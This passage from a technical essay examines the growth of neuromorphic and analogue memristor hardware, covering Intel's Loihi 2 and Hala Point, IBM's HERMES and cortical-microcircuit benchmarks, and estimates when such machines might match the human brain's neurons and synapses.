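Intel also had to decide how to use its transistors. According to WikiChip Fuse's *Intel Introduces 2nd Gen Neuromorphic Research Chip*, Loihi 2 has roughly as many transistors as the first Loihi on half the area. The number of neurons rose from 128,000 to a million, but the number of synapses fell from 128 million to 120 million. (Cutress reports eight times as many synapses in each core. Intel's totals for its largest machine support WikiChip Fuse, since they work out at 111 million per chip.)

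Intel increased the number of neurons per square millimetre about 15-fold, but the number of synapses only 1.8-fold. The synapse increase is close to the increase in transistor density. Most of the growth in neurons came from how Intel divided up the chip, and that can't continue for long, because a neuron with hardly any synapses is of little use.

The number of synapses is hard to increase because each one needs memory on the chip itself, where space is scarce. Loihi 2 has about 25 megabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, over 3,000 times as much, in separate memory chips beside the processor. Even Hala Point, an Intel machine with 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, has only about 29 gigabytes in its neuromorphic cores, less than a single H100. But processors can reach on-chip memory very quickly. Intel gives Hala Point's total memory bandwidth as 16 petabytes a second, 2,000 times the figure Dally gives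 for Nvidia's B200 chip. A network that constantly reads all its connections would benefit from that bandwidth, but it would have to be small enough to fit in the memory.

The clock speeds of ordinary chips stopped rising twenty years ago, so brain-like chips will not gain speed from faster clocks. Digital neuromorphic chips use the same transistors as ordinary chips and face the same limits on switching speed.

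Energy per operation should fall for both kinds of chip as transistors shrink. Katti and colleagues list Loihi 2 at 15 trillion operations per joule and the H100 at 5.65 trillion, but the neuromorphic chip's apparent threefold advantage depends on the network it runs. Intel measured that efficiency on Hala Point, using a network in which it had removed nine out of ten connections and only a tenth of the neurons were active. Intel rates the machine at 20 quadrillion operations a second, but also says it processes about 380 trillion synapses a second. Even if each synapse takes a multiplication and an addition, that's less than a twentieth of the rated operations. The rating therefore seems to include operations that the machine skips. Skipping them saves energy compared with a GPU that would have to do them, but it doesn't help on a network where every connection matters.

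The record of synaptic operations per joule isn't encouraging either. TrueNorth, the chip that IBM unveiled in 2014, performed 400 billion. Dividing Hala Point's 380 trillion synapses a second by its maximum power of 2,600 watts gives about 146 billion, less than half as many, after ten years and several process generations. Hala Point does more with each spike, since its Loihi 2 chips can attach a 32-bit value to it, while TrueNorth's spikes were only on or off. Hala Point's maximum power also covers the whole system. These differences may explain the whole gap, but the figures show no sign of anything like Koomey's law, under which efficiency would have risen more than 70-fold in ten years.

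Brain-like chips would gain little from the specialised designs on Dally's list. They have long used short numbers, so they already had much of the gain from using them. Event-driven chips also can't easily use instructions that multiply large blocks of numbers, because spikes arrive at different times and go to different places. And they already skip far more idle connections than Nvidia's chips do. All this helps to explain why a neuromorphic chip can be efficient from the start. But it also means that the neuromorphic advantage shrank as Nvidia made improvements that neuromorphic designers had already made.

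That process may be nearing its end. Dally expects better sparsity, number formats and data movement to make ordinary AI chips about ten times more efficient, compared with the 1,250-fold gain of the previous twelve years. If he is right, both kinds of chip will depend more on new manufacturing processes, and ordinary chips' growth should slow towards the neuromorphic rate. That would undermine forecasts based on either kind.

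### Low sales and thin software

Neuromorphic chips benefit least from mass production. By late 2025, the five largest designers of AI chips had shipped about 20 million of them. Zhejiang University's Darwin Monkey, which has more neurons than any other machine described here, contains 960 neuromorphic chips.

Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if a rival idea is better. Her main example is deep learning. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time moved data far too slowly for networks with many layers. GPUs, which companies had developed for video games, finally made such networks practical. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, other researchers did the same task with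 two processor cores and four GPUs.

Several groups tried to build special chips for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s. According to Hooker, some were promising, but each new version cost too much and there was no consumer market to pay for it. Ordinary processors were also improving so quickly that a specialised chip could lose its advantage within a generation. That problem has eased now that ordinary chips improve more slowly, but the problem of paying for new versions has not.

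Hooker estimates that developing a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years. Spread over the 1,152 chips in Intel's Hala Point, that would come to $26,000 to $69,000 per chip before manufacturing. Spread over a million chips, it would be $30 to $80 each. Research groups usually work with much less money. Yousefzadeh reports that SENECA, a European neuromorphic project that began in 2020, had received a total of about €4 million by 2025, which is less than the cost of developing one ordinary commercial chip.

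Software is the other problem. Katti and colleagues consider software, training and the choice of applications the main bottleneck for digital neuromorphic chips. The tools for spiking networks are much less mature than those for deep learning. Cutress notes that the standard libraries, PyTorch and TensorFlow, weren't made for spiking networks. Intel released a free framework, Lava, with Loihi 2, partly because researchers lacked common tools and couldn't easily build on each other's work.

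Oliver Rhodes of the University of Manchester told Scallan (2026), in *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing*, that keeping information close to the processors also limits which algorithms can run. His group therefore has to design new algorithms to fit the hardware, whereas a GPU programmer can usually start from one that already works.

Better software can also make existing chips more useful. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing capacity of the chips grew only 2.6-fold. Neuromorphic chips have few programmers to find such improvements.

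The more AI companies specialise their chips, the harder it may become for a different design to compete. Hooker describes how capsule networks, an unusual kind of image-recognition network, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips optimised for multiplying matrices. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about language models, citing text diffusion, an alternative to the transformer that might be better but lacks efficient hardware.

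This argument is hard to weigh. Hooker admits that nobody can easily test whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware, and some ideas fail because they are bad. Also, gamers paid for the development of GPUs long before AI companies wanted them, and sales of chips for robots, drones and sensors could fund neuromorphic development in the same way. Katti and colleagues think these low-power uses suit neuromorphic chips much better than data centres do. But chips for a drone would probably be small and cheap, and might not lead to large machines.

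Sales of brain-like chips are also low partly because companies believe ordinary chips are enough. If companies became convinced that human-level AI needed brain-like hardware, they would have a strong reason to buy it, and they already spend tens of billions of dollars a quarter on chips. The historical growth of neuromorphic computing would then be a poor guide to its future growth. Even with that money, a new chip would take two or three years and the software would still have to catch up, but these delays are short compared with the decades that separate most forecasts.

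### The machines built so far

The table below lists single chips and large systems separately, because a maker can enlarge a system by adding chips. The figures for TrueNorth and SpiNNaker2 come mainly from Katti and colleagues, and those for the Loihi chips and the first SpiNNaker mainly from WikiChip Fuse and Cutress. Intel published the figures for Pohoiki Springs, its large 2020 system, except for the synapse count, which is 768 chips multiplied by 128 million synapses per chip.

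| Machine | Date | Process node | Neurons | Synapses | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | | | | | |
| TrueNorth | 2014 | 28 nm | 1 million | 256 million | 0.065 W |
| Loihi 1 | 2018 | 14 nm | 128,000 | 128 million | under 0.65 W (in Pohoiki Springs) |
| SpiNNaker2 | 2019 (design) | 22 nm | depends on program | depends on program | 0.72 W |
| Loihi 2 | 2021 | Intel 4 (formerly called 7 nm) | 1 million | 120 million | 2.26 W |
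| **Systems** | | | | | |
| SpiNNaker 1 | by 2019 | 130 nm | 1 billion | depends on program | 100 kW |
| Pohoiki Springs | 2020 | 14 nm | 100 million | 98 billion | under 500 W |
| Hala Point | 2024 | Intel 4 | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | up to 2,600 W |
| Darwin Monkey | 2025 | not announced with the machine | over 2 billion | over 100 billion | about 2,000 W |

The SpiNNaker machines have no fixed number of synapses because they simulate neurons in software on many small general-purpose processors, a million of them in the first version.

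The figures for Darwin Monkey come from its makers. Zhejiang University's *World's first 2-billion-neuron brain-inspired computer unveiled by ZJU* (2025) describes 15 servers, each with 64 Darwin-III chips of 2.35 million neurons, which comes to a little over 2 billion neurons. insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil 'Brain-Like' Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025) reports more than 100 billion synapses in total. Zhejiang University compares the number of neurons to a macaque's, but the machine has only about 50 synapses per neuron, less than half of Hala Point's ratio.

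Single chips have improved surprisingly little. TrueNorth had a million neurons in 2014, and Loihi 2 had the same number seven years later, with fewer than half the synapses. This is partly because TrueNorth was very large, at 430 square millimetres. Synapses per square millimetre rose 6.5-fold between the two chips, doubling every 2.6 years, which is slower than Moore's law. This rate is only approximate because the two chips use different kinds of synapse.

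New generations of brain-like chips don't arrive often either. In July 2026, Intel's page on neuromorphic research still described Loihi 2, a chip from 2021. Over the same period, Nvidia went from the A100 to the H100 and then to Blackwell.

The largest brain-like machines have improved much more in energy efficiency than in size. SpiNNaker had reached a billion neurons by 2019, and the record has only about doubled in the six years since. SpiNNaker used 100 kilowatts for its billion neurons, while Darwin Monkey uses 2 kilowatts for two billion, a hundredfold increase in neurons per watt. Much of this gain came from catching up with existing technology, because SpiNNaker's manufacturing process was already old when its makers finished the full machine, and its general-purpose processors use more energy than dedicated circuits.

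### When would a neuromorphic machine match the brain's size?

The usual way to extrapolate is to take one maker's machines and assume that they keep growing at the same rate. Intel announced Pohoiki Springs in March 2020 and Hala Point in April 2024, about 4.1 years later. The number of neurons grew from 100 million to 1.15 billion, or 11.5-fold. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 75 times as many as Hala Point. If growth continues at the same rate, the time needed is:

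4.1 years × log(75) / log(11.5) = 7.2 years

Intel would therefore have a machine with as many neurons as a human brain in mid-2031. Zhejiang University's Darwin Mouse machine had a little over 100 million neurons in September 2020, and its Darwin Monkey had 20 times as many five years later. At that rate, the university would reach the human brain's 86 billion neurons in late 2031.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because both calculations count neurons rather than synapses. Hala Point has about 111 synapses per neuron. If the brain has 100 trillion synapses, as Moravec assumed, it has about 1,200 per neuron, and the model of cortex that Senk and colleagues use has 3,900. A machine with 86 billion neurons and as many synapses per neuron as Hala Point would have less than a tenth of even Moravec's 100 trillion synapses.

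The date depends heavily on what one counts, as the table shows. Pohoiki Springs had about 98 billion synapses and Hala Point has 128 billion, an increase of only 1.3-fold in four years. Reaching 100 trillion would require another 780-fold increase, which would take more than a century at that rate.

| What grows | Growth observed | Doubling time | Brain-sized machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, Intel's machines | 11.5-fold in 4.1 years | 1.2 years | 2031 |
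| Synapses, if they grew as fast as Intel's neurons | none; assumed | 1.2 years | 2035 |
| Neurons, largest machine from any maker | 2-fold in 6 years | 6 years | about 2058 |
| Synapses per square millimetre, with Hala Point's total chip area | 1.7-fold in 4.1 years | 5.5 years | about 2077 |
| Synapses, Intel's machines | 1.3-fold in 4.1 years | 11 years | about 2127 |

None of these dates deserves much confidence, since each is based on only two machines. The early dates are especially doubtful because Intel got so much of its growth by giving each neuron fewer synapses. The date of 2127 is also misleading, because Intel could have built a larger machine. Loihi 2 is about half the size of the first Loihi, so Hala Point contains less silicon than Pohoiki Springs did.

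Hala Point has 1.5 times as many chips as Pohoiki Springs, and each chip has 7.7 times as many neurons. Neurons per chip grew about 1.65-fold a year, almost exactly the rate at which Pilz and colleagues found performance per chip growing in AI supercomputers. But Intel increased the number of chips by only 10% a year, while the builders of AI supercomputers increased it by 60%. The number of synapses per chip fell by 13% over the period, so the whole increase in total synapses came from adding chips.

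If adding chips is what matters, the date of a brain-sized neuromorphic machine depends mostly on how much someone is willing to spend. Matching the brain's 100 trillion synapses would take about 780 Hala Points, which would contain 900,000 Loihi 2 chips and draw at most 2 megawatts. Loihi 2 chips are small, so these would use only about 28 square metres of silicon, compared with roughly 160 for the 200,000 processors in xAI's Colossus. Someone with xAI's budget could probably have paid for such a machine by 2025.

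This estimate uses Intel's own synapse count, which is generous because Hala Point's 29 gigabytes of memory leave fewer than two bits for each of its 128 billion synapses. If every synapse needed an eight-bit weight, matching the brain would take about 3,400 Hala Points. They would contain 4 million chips and draw 9 megawatts. The chips would cover about 120 square metres, still a smaller area than the chips in Colossus. The same weights would fit in the memory of 1,250 H100s, but the H100s would read them far more slowly.

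There are better reasons than cost to doubt that such a machine would be useful. Nobody has shown that hundreds of Hala Points could exchange spikes quickly enough to work as one network, and nobody knows what program would make it intelligent. It might not save energy either. Enough Hala Points for 70 trillion synapses would draw up to 1.4 megawatts, even at fewer than two bits per synapse, while Ahmad estimates that GPUs would draw about one megawatt. The machine might be faster, though, since Intel says a full Hala Point can run its neurons 20 times faster than a brain.

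## Laboratory results on analogue and memristor hardware

A brain-sized machine built from Intel's digital chips would need a lot of silicon. Analogue hardware might make synapses smaller and cheaper, since a single device can both store a weight and multiply by it. Laboratories have built many such devices and shown that they can do the arithmetic. Making them accurate is difficult, however, and the cost of accuracy falls only slowly as manufacturing improves.

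### How the circuits multiply and add

Many analogue neuron circuits compute with currents. *Precise neural network computation with imprecise analog devices* (2016) describes a design in which each neuron circuit sends its output as a voltage to a row of synapse circuits. Each synapse works as a current mirror, in which the current through one transistor sets the current through another. Making the second transistor three times as wide as the first multiplies the current by three. The currents from many synapses add up on a shared wire and drive the next neuron.

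A memristor crossbar multiplies and adds with far fewer parts. A memristor is a two-terminal device whose resistance depends on the voltages previously applied to it, so it can store a number as a resistance. *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (Sadoun, Farsa and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 1971 prediction by Leon Chua and the first working device to HP Labs in 2008. Many memristors change resistance by growing and breaking a conducting filament inside an oxide. Phase-change memristors instead use a material that conducts well when crystalline and poorly when amorphous, and current pulses heat the material to switch it between the two states.

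In a crossbar, a memristor connects each row wire to each column wire. Its conductance G, the inverse of its resistance, is the stored weight. Ohm's law gives the multiplication and Kirchhoff's current law the addition, so each column carries a current of:

I(column j) = Σ G(row i, column j) × V(row i)

Here is a crossbar with two rows and two columns, with conductances in microsiemens (µS) and currents in microamperes (µA):

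| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, at 0.2 V | 10 µS gives 2 µA | 40 µS gives 8 µA |
| Row 2, at 0.1 V | 30 µS gives 3 µA | 20 µS gives 2 µA |
| Total current | 5 µA | 10 µA |

The grid does four multiplications and two additions in one step. A grid with 256 rows and 256 columns would do 65,536 multiplications, also in one step.

The weakness of this method is that errors in conductance pass into the answer. In the example, if the 40 µS device really has a conductance of 44 µS, column 2 produces 10.8 µA instead of 10 µA. A digital circuit only has to distinguish a 0 from a 1, so a variation of that size usually doesn't change the result.

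### Why smaller transistors help less

Gielen, Dehaene and colleagues (2007), in *Analog and Digital Circuit Design in 65 nm CMOS*, compare what analogue and digital circuits gain from shrinking. If every dimension and voltage falls by a factor S, digital logic ideally becomes S² times denser and S times faster, and each gate uses S² times less power. Analogue circuits gain the speed but not much of the density, because noise and mismatch limit how small their most important transistors can be.

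Mismatch is the random difference between two transistors of the same design on the same chip. IEEE's *Transistor Mismatch* credits the standard rule to Marcel Pelgrom and colleagues, who published it in 1989:

σ = A / √(W × L)

Here σ is the spread of the difference in threshold voltage, W and L are the width and length of the transistor's gate, and A is a constant for each manufacturing process. A larger gate averages out more of the random variation in its atoms and edges. To halve σ, a designer has to double √(W × L), which takes four times the gate area. One extra bit of precision halves the allowable error, so it also requires four times the area.

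*Ultra-Low-Power FDSOI Neural Circuits for Extreme-Edge Neuromorphic Intelligence* (2020) reports 500 simulations of an analogue neuron with random mismatch and settings that should have made it fire 70 times a second. The firing rate had a standard deviation of 9.26 times a second, or 13%. With no other changes, the transistors responsible would have to be four times as large to reduce this to 6.5%, and a hundred times as large to reduce it to 1.3%.

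A has fallen in newer processes, but slowly. *Digital Calibration Method for High Resolution in Analog/RF Designs* (Liu, 2015) reports that feature sizes fell fourfold between the 180-nanometre and 45-nanometre processes, while A only roughly halved. Digital circuits could therefore become 16 times denser. Shrinking the gate area of analogue circuits 16-fold would have doubled their mismatch, so designers who wanted to keep mismatch constant could shrink the area only fourfold.

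Digital density could thus double four times while analogue density, at constant accuracy, doubled twice. If digital density doubles every two years, analogue density would double about every four. Over 20 years, digital density would grow about 1,000-fold and analogue density about 32-fold. The factor of two in the growth rate is only a rough guide, because Liu's comparison stops at 45 nanometres. More recent transistors match each other more closely in some ways, though the rough edges of very small ones make matching worse.

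Gielen and colleagues describe a similar rule for power. For a given manufacturing process, speed times accuracy squared, divided by power, is roughly constant, so halving the error at the same speed takes four times the power. Smaller transistors also run at lower voltages, which weakens the signal. A new process may therefore save no power at a fixed speed and accuracy.

Designers have found several ways around these limits. Liu describes building more small elements than a circuit needs and letting a digital controller choose the best combination. There are 924 ways to choose 6 elements out of 12, for example, so one of them is likely to come very close to the target. *Investigating Energy Bounds of Analog Compute-in-Memory with Local Normalization* (2026) applies Pelgrom's rule to capacitors. Adding four bits of range to its circuit would conventionally take 16 times the capacitor area,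 but adding a stage that adjusts the gain reduces this to 2.6 times.

Another option is to let the network adapt to its faulty parts. *Neuromorphic electronic circuits for building autonomous cognitive systems* (2014) favours this approach, because circuits large enough to match each other well would leave room for far fewer neurons. *Neuromorphic hardware for somatosensory neuroprostheses* reports that learning has corrected mismatch on BrainScaleS-2, an analogue system that runs 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than biology. But weights learned to work around one chip's faults may not work on another chip, whereas a digital network can run unchanged on a million chips.

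### Converters, drift and wear

A crossbar outputs currents, which most designs turn into digital numbers with analogue-to-digital converters before sending them elsewhere on the chip. In *Approximate ADCs for In-Memory Computing*, Ghosh, Sadana and colleagues (2024) found that these converters consumed more than 85% of the power used for computing in recently reported designs. In such a design, even memristors that used no energy would save less than 15% of that power.

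In a larger crossbar, each converter serves more multiplications, but the conversion is harder. Adding 256 five-bit weights can give a 13-bit total. Most totals fall in a small part of that range, because positive and negative terms partly cancel. *SMART-AIMC* (2026) explains that with h rows, the range of possible totals grows in proportion to h, but their typical spread grows only as √h. With 256 rows, the typical spread fills a sixteenth as much of the range as with one row, so the converter needs about four more bits to measure the totals equally well.

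*A Reconfigurable Computing In-Memory Macro with Charge-sharing-based Weighted Accumulator* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit that becomes less efficient as its precision increases. The circuit, built from ordinary memory cells on a 65-nanometre process, performs 1,023 trillion operations per joule with one-bit inputs, two-bit weights and one-bit outputs. With seven-bit inputs, four-bit weights and seven-bit outputs, it performs 8.4 trillion, or 122 times fewer. Record efficiencies for analogue chips could therefore rise steeply just because designers used fewer bits.

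Memristors add problems of their own. Sadoun and colleagues put the usual spread in resistance, between devices and between one write and the next, at 5 to 30%. Phase-change devices also drift after programming. Their conductance at time t follows this formula:

G(t) = G(t₀) × (t / t₀)^(−ν)

Suppose the drift exponent ν is 0.05 for one device and 0.04 for its neighbour. Between one second and one day after programming, the first device's conductance falls to 57% of its starting value and the second's falls to 63%. A chip can correct the average loss by scaling up its results, but the 12% difference between the two devices remains.

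Memristors also wear out when a chip rewrites them. Banad (2026), in *Emerging 2D Materials for Beyond von Neumann Computing*, gives typical figures for several kinds of device. ("2D" materials are sheets only an atom or so thick, such as graphene.)

| Device | Bits per device | Rewrites before failure |
|---|---|---|
| Memristors with 2D materials | 4–6 | 10⁶–10⁹ |
| Phase-change memory | 4–6 | 10⁹–10¹⁰ |
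| Ferroelectric memory | 2–4 | 10¹⁰–10¹² |
| Magnetic memory (STT-MRAM) | 1–2 | more than 10¹⁵ |

The devices that store the most bits tend to wear out soonest. This is a serious problem for a machine that learns continuously, as Ahmad thinks an intelligent one must. If a synapse changed ten times a second, it would reach a billion rewrites in about three years. If the machine ran and learned a thousand times faster than a brain, it would reach a billion in 28 hours. Wear could therefore limit how fast such a machine can usefully run, even if its circuits could run faster.

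One way to reduce wear is to write to the memristors less often. *Making Analog Training Scale* (2026) describes earlier systems that add up small weight changes in a digital buffer before sending pulses to the memristors, but this brings back some of the digital memory that memristors were supposed to replace. The paper proposes better ways to match the weights and signals to the hardware, and regards scaling analogue training to modern networks such as transformers as an unsolved problem.

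### IBM's HERMES

*A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues, 2022) describes HERMES, the most thoroughly documented memristor chip, built at IBM on a 14-nanometre process. It has 64 crossbars of 256 by 256 weights, for a total of about 4.2 million. Each weight uses four phase-change devices, two for positive values and two for negative ones, because a conductance can't be negative. To set a weight, the chip sends a pulse, measures the result and adjusts the next pulse, up to 30 times. Even then, the crossbars are only as precise as a digital chip with weights of three to four bits.

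That was enough for small networks. On CIFAR-10, a standard test with ten categories of small images, HERMES classified 92.81% of images correctly, compared with 93.67% for the same network in software. A second network captioned photographs about as well as it did in software. IBM's team had trained the networks on ordinary computers, adding artificial noise to prepare them for the chip. HERMES also needed outside circuits to carry data between layers.

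Katti and colleagues list HERMES at 2.48 or 9.76 trillion operations per joule, depending on the mode, and Nvidia's H100 at 5.65 trillion. The higher HERMES figure is for a fast mode that reads positive and negative products together. The lower one is for a more accurate mode that reads them in four separate steps. IBM used the more accurate mode for all its accuracy tests, so HERMES has shown good accuracy only at less than half the H100's rated efficiency.

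The H100's rating is also generous, because it includes multiplications that the chip skips when half of the weights are zero. Without those, it would be about 2.8 trillion operations per joule, close to HERMES's accurate mode. Reaching a similar efficiency is an achievement for HERMES, which is made with a 14-nanometre process while the H100 is made with a 5-nanometre one. But HERMES's figure covers only the multiplications at full load. Le Gallo and colleagues measured 5.24 microjoules for one step of the captioning network's main unit. Even if that step used every weight on the chip, the efficiency would be only 1.6 trillion operations per joule.

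HERMES does much worse on chip area, which matters for price. In its accurate mode, it performs about 0.11 trillion operations a second per square millimetre, while the H100 performs about 2.4 trillion, not counting skipped work. HERMES also stores only 29,000 weights per square millimetre. Intel's Loihi 2 has enough memory for about 1.6 million four-bit weights in the same area, 55 times as many. The memristors are small, but HERMES needs four for each weight and a converter for every row. A machine with 100 trillion synapses would need about 24 million HERMES chips, totalling 3,400 square metres of silicon.

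HERMES is a research chip, so a product could be much denser. Le Gallo and colleagues suggest increasing the density by packing the memory closer to the transistors or stacking it in layers. *Analogue in-memory computing coming of age* says that the chip shows many of the necessary building blocks and that the technology needs further advances.

### The Peking University chip

In July 2026, a team led by Yang Yuchao of Peking University described a phase-change memristor chip in *Science*. The university's announcement, *PKU-led research team develops world’s first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026), also reports that the chip was up to 478.18 times faster than Nvidia's A100, but the comparisons with the brain and the A100 are both easy to misread.

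The 478-fold figure comes from cortical surface reconstruction, which computes a three-dimensional mesh of the folded surfaces of the brain's grey and white matter. Chik (2026), in *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’*, reports that a reconstruction took less than half a second. The chip models the shape of a brain and doesn't simulate neurons, so it has no real-time factor, and "matching the speed of the human brain" can't mean that it thinks at a person's pace.

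*A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors* (2026) gives a range of 50.38 to 478.18 times for the complete task, with timings from "hardware measurements and simulations". The method combines a neural network with equations that describe gradual change. After each step, the system checks its error and sets the size of the next step. The chip takes 2.12 milliseconds per iteration, and its designers deliberately used conductance drift, which is normally a defect.

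A GPU is fastest when it can do many things at once, so it is poorly suited to a calculation in which each step has to wait for the previous one. The speed-up is therefore weak evidence of how the chip would compare on a large network with plenty of parallel work. The A100 was also two Nvidia generations old by then. The comparison with other specialised chips is more informative, and it showed an advantage of 3.82 to 36.27 times in speed and 11.75 to 24.73 times in power. Those are still large gains for a chip made on an old 40-nanometre process, with arrays covering only 0.28 square millimetres. The results show that memristors can be very fast at a suitable task, but results from one chip aren't enough to establish a growth rate.

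### Wiring, and the heat of stacked chips

Even perfect memristors would need wires between them. Katti and colleagues claim that the energy for moving data grows roughly as N³ with system size N in a conventional computer, as N² when memory sits beside the processors on a flat chip, and as little as N^(3/2) when memory sits in stacked layers. If N grew a hundredfold, energy would grow a millionfold, 10,000-fold or 1,000-fold, respectively. *Dendrocentric learning for synthetic intelligence* (Boahen, 2022) derives the N² and N^(3/2) rates from a simple model. The N³ rate deserves less confidence because Katti and colleagues don't derive it.

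Boahen assumes that wires fill most of the chip, that sending signals along them uses most of the energy, and that a signal's energy is proportional to the distance it travels. Each of N neurons has one long wire that crosses the chip and n short connections one unit long. If W is the total amount of wire and D is the number of dimensions, the chip's side has length W^(1/D), and so:

W = N × (W^(1/D) + n)

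With 256 neurons and 80 connections each, a flat chip needs 102,400 units of wire and a cube needs about 28,300, or 3.6 times less. When the number of neurons, N, is very large, the long wires make up nearly all of the wire, and the number of connections per neuron, n, hardly matters. On a flat chip, the total wire length W is then about N × W^(1/2), so W grows as N². In a cube, W is about N × W^(1/3), so it grows as N^(3/2). Energy grows at the same rate as W if the same fraction of neurons signals each time.

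These exponents may be less of a problem than they appear. The energy per synapse stays constant if the number of connections per neuron grows in proportion to N on a flat chip or √N in a cube. The model also gives each neuron its own long wire, while digital neuromorphic chips send packets over shared wires. Boahen calculates that with packets, energy on a flat chip grows as N^1.75 times the logarithm of N, and that sharing wires saves energy above about 200,000 neurons.

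Stacking shortens the wires but makes it harder to remove heat. On a flat chip with N neurons, heat and surface area both grow as N². In a cube, heat grows as N^(3/2) but surface area grows only as N. A stacked chip with 100 times as many neurons would produce 1,000 times the heat but have only 100 times the surface to shed it, so the fraction of neurons that signal would have to fall tenfold. Boahen shows that this limit allows only a fixed number of active neurons per layer, however large the layers are.

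The brain also keeps most of its neurons quiet, so this limit might suit a brain-like machine better than a GPU. Stanford's *Current Projects*, a page from Boahen's laboratory, suggests letting one signal stand for a choice among all the neurons in a layer, so that one signal from a layer of 1,024 neurons would carry ten bits. Boahen also proposes artificial dendrites that respond to the order in which signals arrive, which would depend less on precise weights. If this works, it would ease the heat and accuracy problems, but it requires new hardware and a new way of learning.

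### Could these materials start a trend of their own?

The 2026 roadmaps describe a technology that is still several steps from regular product generations. Sadoun and colleagues reviewed memristors for cameras that report only changes in brightness. They placed existing hardware at levels 2 to 5 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, and found that three of the six proposed applications rested entirely on projections. Of the 146 publications they included, only seven described a physical memristor responding to light or to signals from such a camera. One of their near-term goals, useful but very far from a machine the size of a brain, is a system that recognises hand gestures with 90% accuracy within five milliseconds, using at most ten milliwatts.

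Banad, who also co-wrote that review, sets out a plan for 2026 to 2031 that ends with a single demonstration chip combining graphene transistors, a memristor crossbar, spiking circuits and light emitters. Laboratories have made each part separately, but nobody has put them all on one wafer, and Banad calls the schedule deliberately aggressive. Even if the plan succeeds, one chip in 2031 would not be enough to establish a growth rate to extrapolate.

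Katti and colleagues expect analogue and in-memory designs to improve energy efficiency by 10 to 100 times over the next 10 to 20 years, compared with 28-nanometre chips of 2020. That would mean efficiency doubling somewhere between every six years (a tenfold gain in 20 years) and every 1.5 years (a hundredfold gain in ten). Ordinary AI chips have recently doubled their efficiency every two years. At that pace they would gain 32-fold in ten years and 1,000-fold in twenty. Unless the most optimistic forecast comes true, analogue chips would catch up only if ordinary ones slowed down. Ordinary chips could slow down, since Dally expects better designs to bring only about another tenfold gain.

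Faster growth is most likely to come from making the devices smaller. Adding more bits to each device helps less, because going from four bits to five stores only 25% more information but halves the error the device can tolerate. Katti and colleagues describe a 128-by-128 grid of ferroelectric diodes that holds two kilobytes. They estimate that shrinking each diode to 90 nanometres could fit 100 megabytes into a similar area, a 50,000-fold increase. If engineers managed that in ten years, capacity would double about every eight months. But chipmakers have long been able to make 90-nanometre features, so most of this growth would come from catching up with existing manufacturing. After that, the devices would probably shrink no faster than other chips, and extrapolating from the first ten years would give far too early a date for brain-sized machines.

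## The same model of cortex run on different machines

Comparisons between brain-like and ordinary chips are usually uneven, because each maker picks a network that suits its chip. The closest thing to a controlled test is a simulation of one small patch of cortex, which research groups have run on ordinary processors, GPUs and several kinds of brain-like machine. The results show how fast each machine runs the same network, and give some evidence on whether that speed improves as transistors shrink.

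### The model and how researchers check it

The cortical microcircuit model, which Potjans and Diesmann published in 2014, represents the cortex under one square millimetre of the brain's surface. It has about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. The neurons lie in four layers, each with one population that excites other neurons and one that inhibits them. All the neurons follow the same leaky integrate-and-fire model. The network's structure is defined by the sizes of the eight populations and an 8-by-8 table of the probabilities that a neuron in one population connects to a neuron in another.

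According to *Building on models* (Plesser, Davison and colleagues, 2025), this model became the standard benchmark partly because it is easy to share. It takes fewer than 400 lines of Python and has a version that works with many simulators. The first study to compare machines on it also helped, by giving later groups a set of checks and two simple measures to report, the time taken and the energy per synaptic event.

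The model is also about the smallest network that gives each neuron most of its natural local synapses while keeping the natural probability that two neurons connect. In larger networks, the number of synapses grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. Signals between distant neurons also take longer, which gives a machine more time to deliver them. Plesser and colleagues therefore expect larger models to be relatively easy to run once machines can handle this one.

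The model advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so a machine that keeps up with the brain has to finish 10,000 steps a second. Ten seconds of activity contain about 2.5 million spikes, or roughly three a second for each neuron, and 9.6 billion synaptic events.

Two correct simulations don't produce the same spikes, because machines round numbers differently and draw different random numbers. Researchers therefore compare a simulation's statistics with those of a trusted one: how often neurons fire, how irregular the gaps between spikes are, and how strongly different neurons' firing is correlated. Senk and colleagues recommend simulating 15 minutes of biological time for this check, because researchers can't distinguish the model's real correlations from chance ones in short runs.

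The check doesn't detect one important shortcut. According to Senk and colleagues, the correlations stay the same if a simulator replaces the synapses' varied weights with their averages. A machine can therefore pass without storing 300 million separate weights, and can even recreate the connections from a random-number generator whenever it needs them. This saves a lot of memory, but it wouldn't work for a machine whose synapses change as it learns.

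### Results from 2018 to 2023

The table gives the main results Senk and colleagues collected. Several come from FPGAs (field-programmable gate arrays), chips whose circuits a user can rearrange after manufacture. The simulation on INC-3000, an IBM machine, used 345 of its 432 FPGAs. A group in Aachen designed neuroAIx, a cluster of 35 FPGAs, specifically to simulate brain tissue.

| Year | Machine | Process node | Real-time factor | Energy per synaptic event (microjoules) |
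|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 12 computers with Intel CPUs | 22 nm | 2.5 | 9.9 |
| 2018 | SpiNNaker, 6 boards | 130 nm | 20 | 4.4 |
| 2018 | Nvidia V100 GPU | 12 nm | 1.8 | 0.47 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 130 nm | 1 | 0.60 |
| 2021 | Nvidia Titan RTX GPU | 12 nm | 0.70 | not given |
| 2022 | 2 computers with AMD CPUs | 7 nm | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 2022 | INC-3000 | 28 nm | 0.25 | 0.284 |
| 2023 | Nvidia RTX 4090 GPU | 5 nm | 0.27 | 0.074 |
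| 2023 | neuroAIx | 28 nm | 0.05 | 0.048 |

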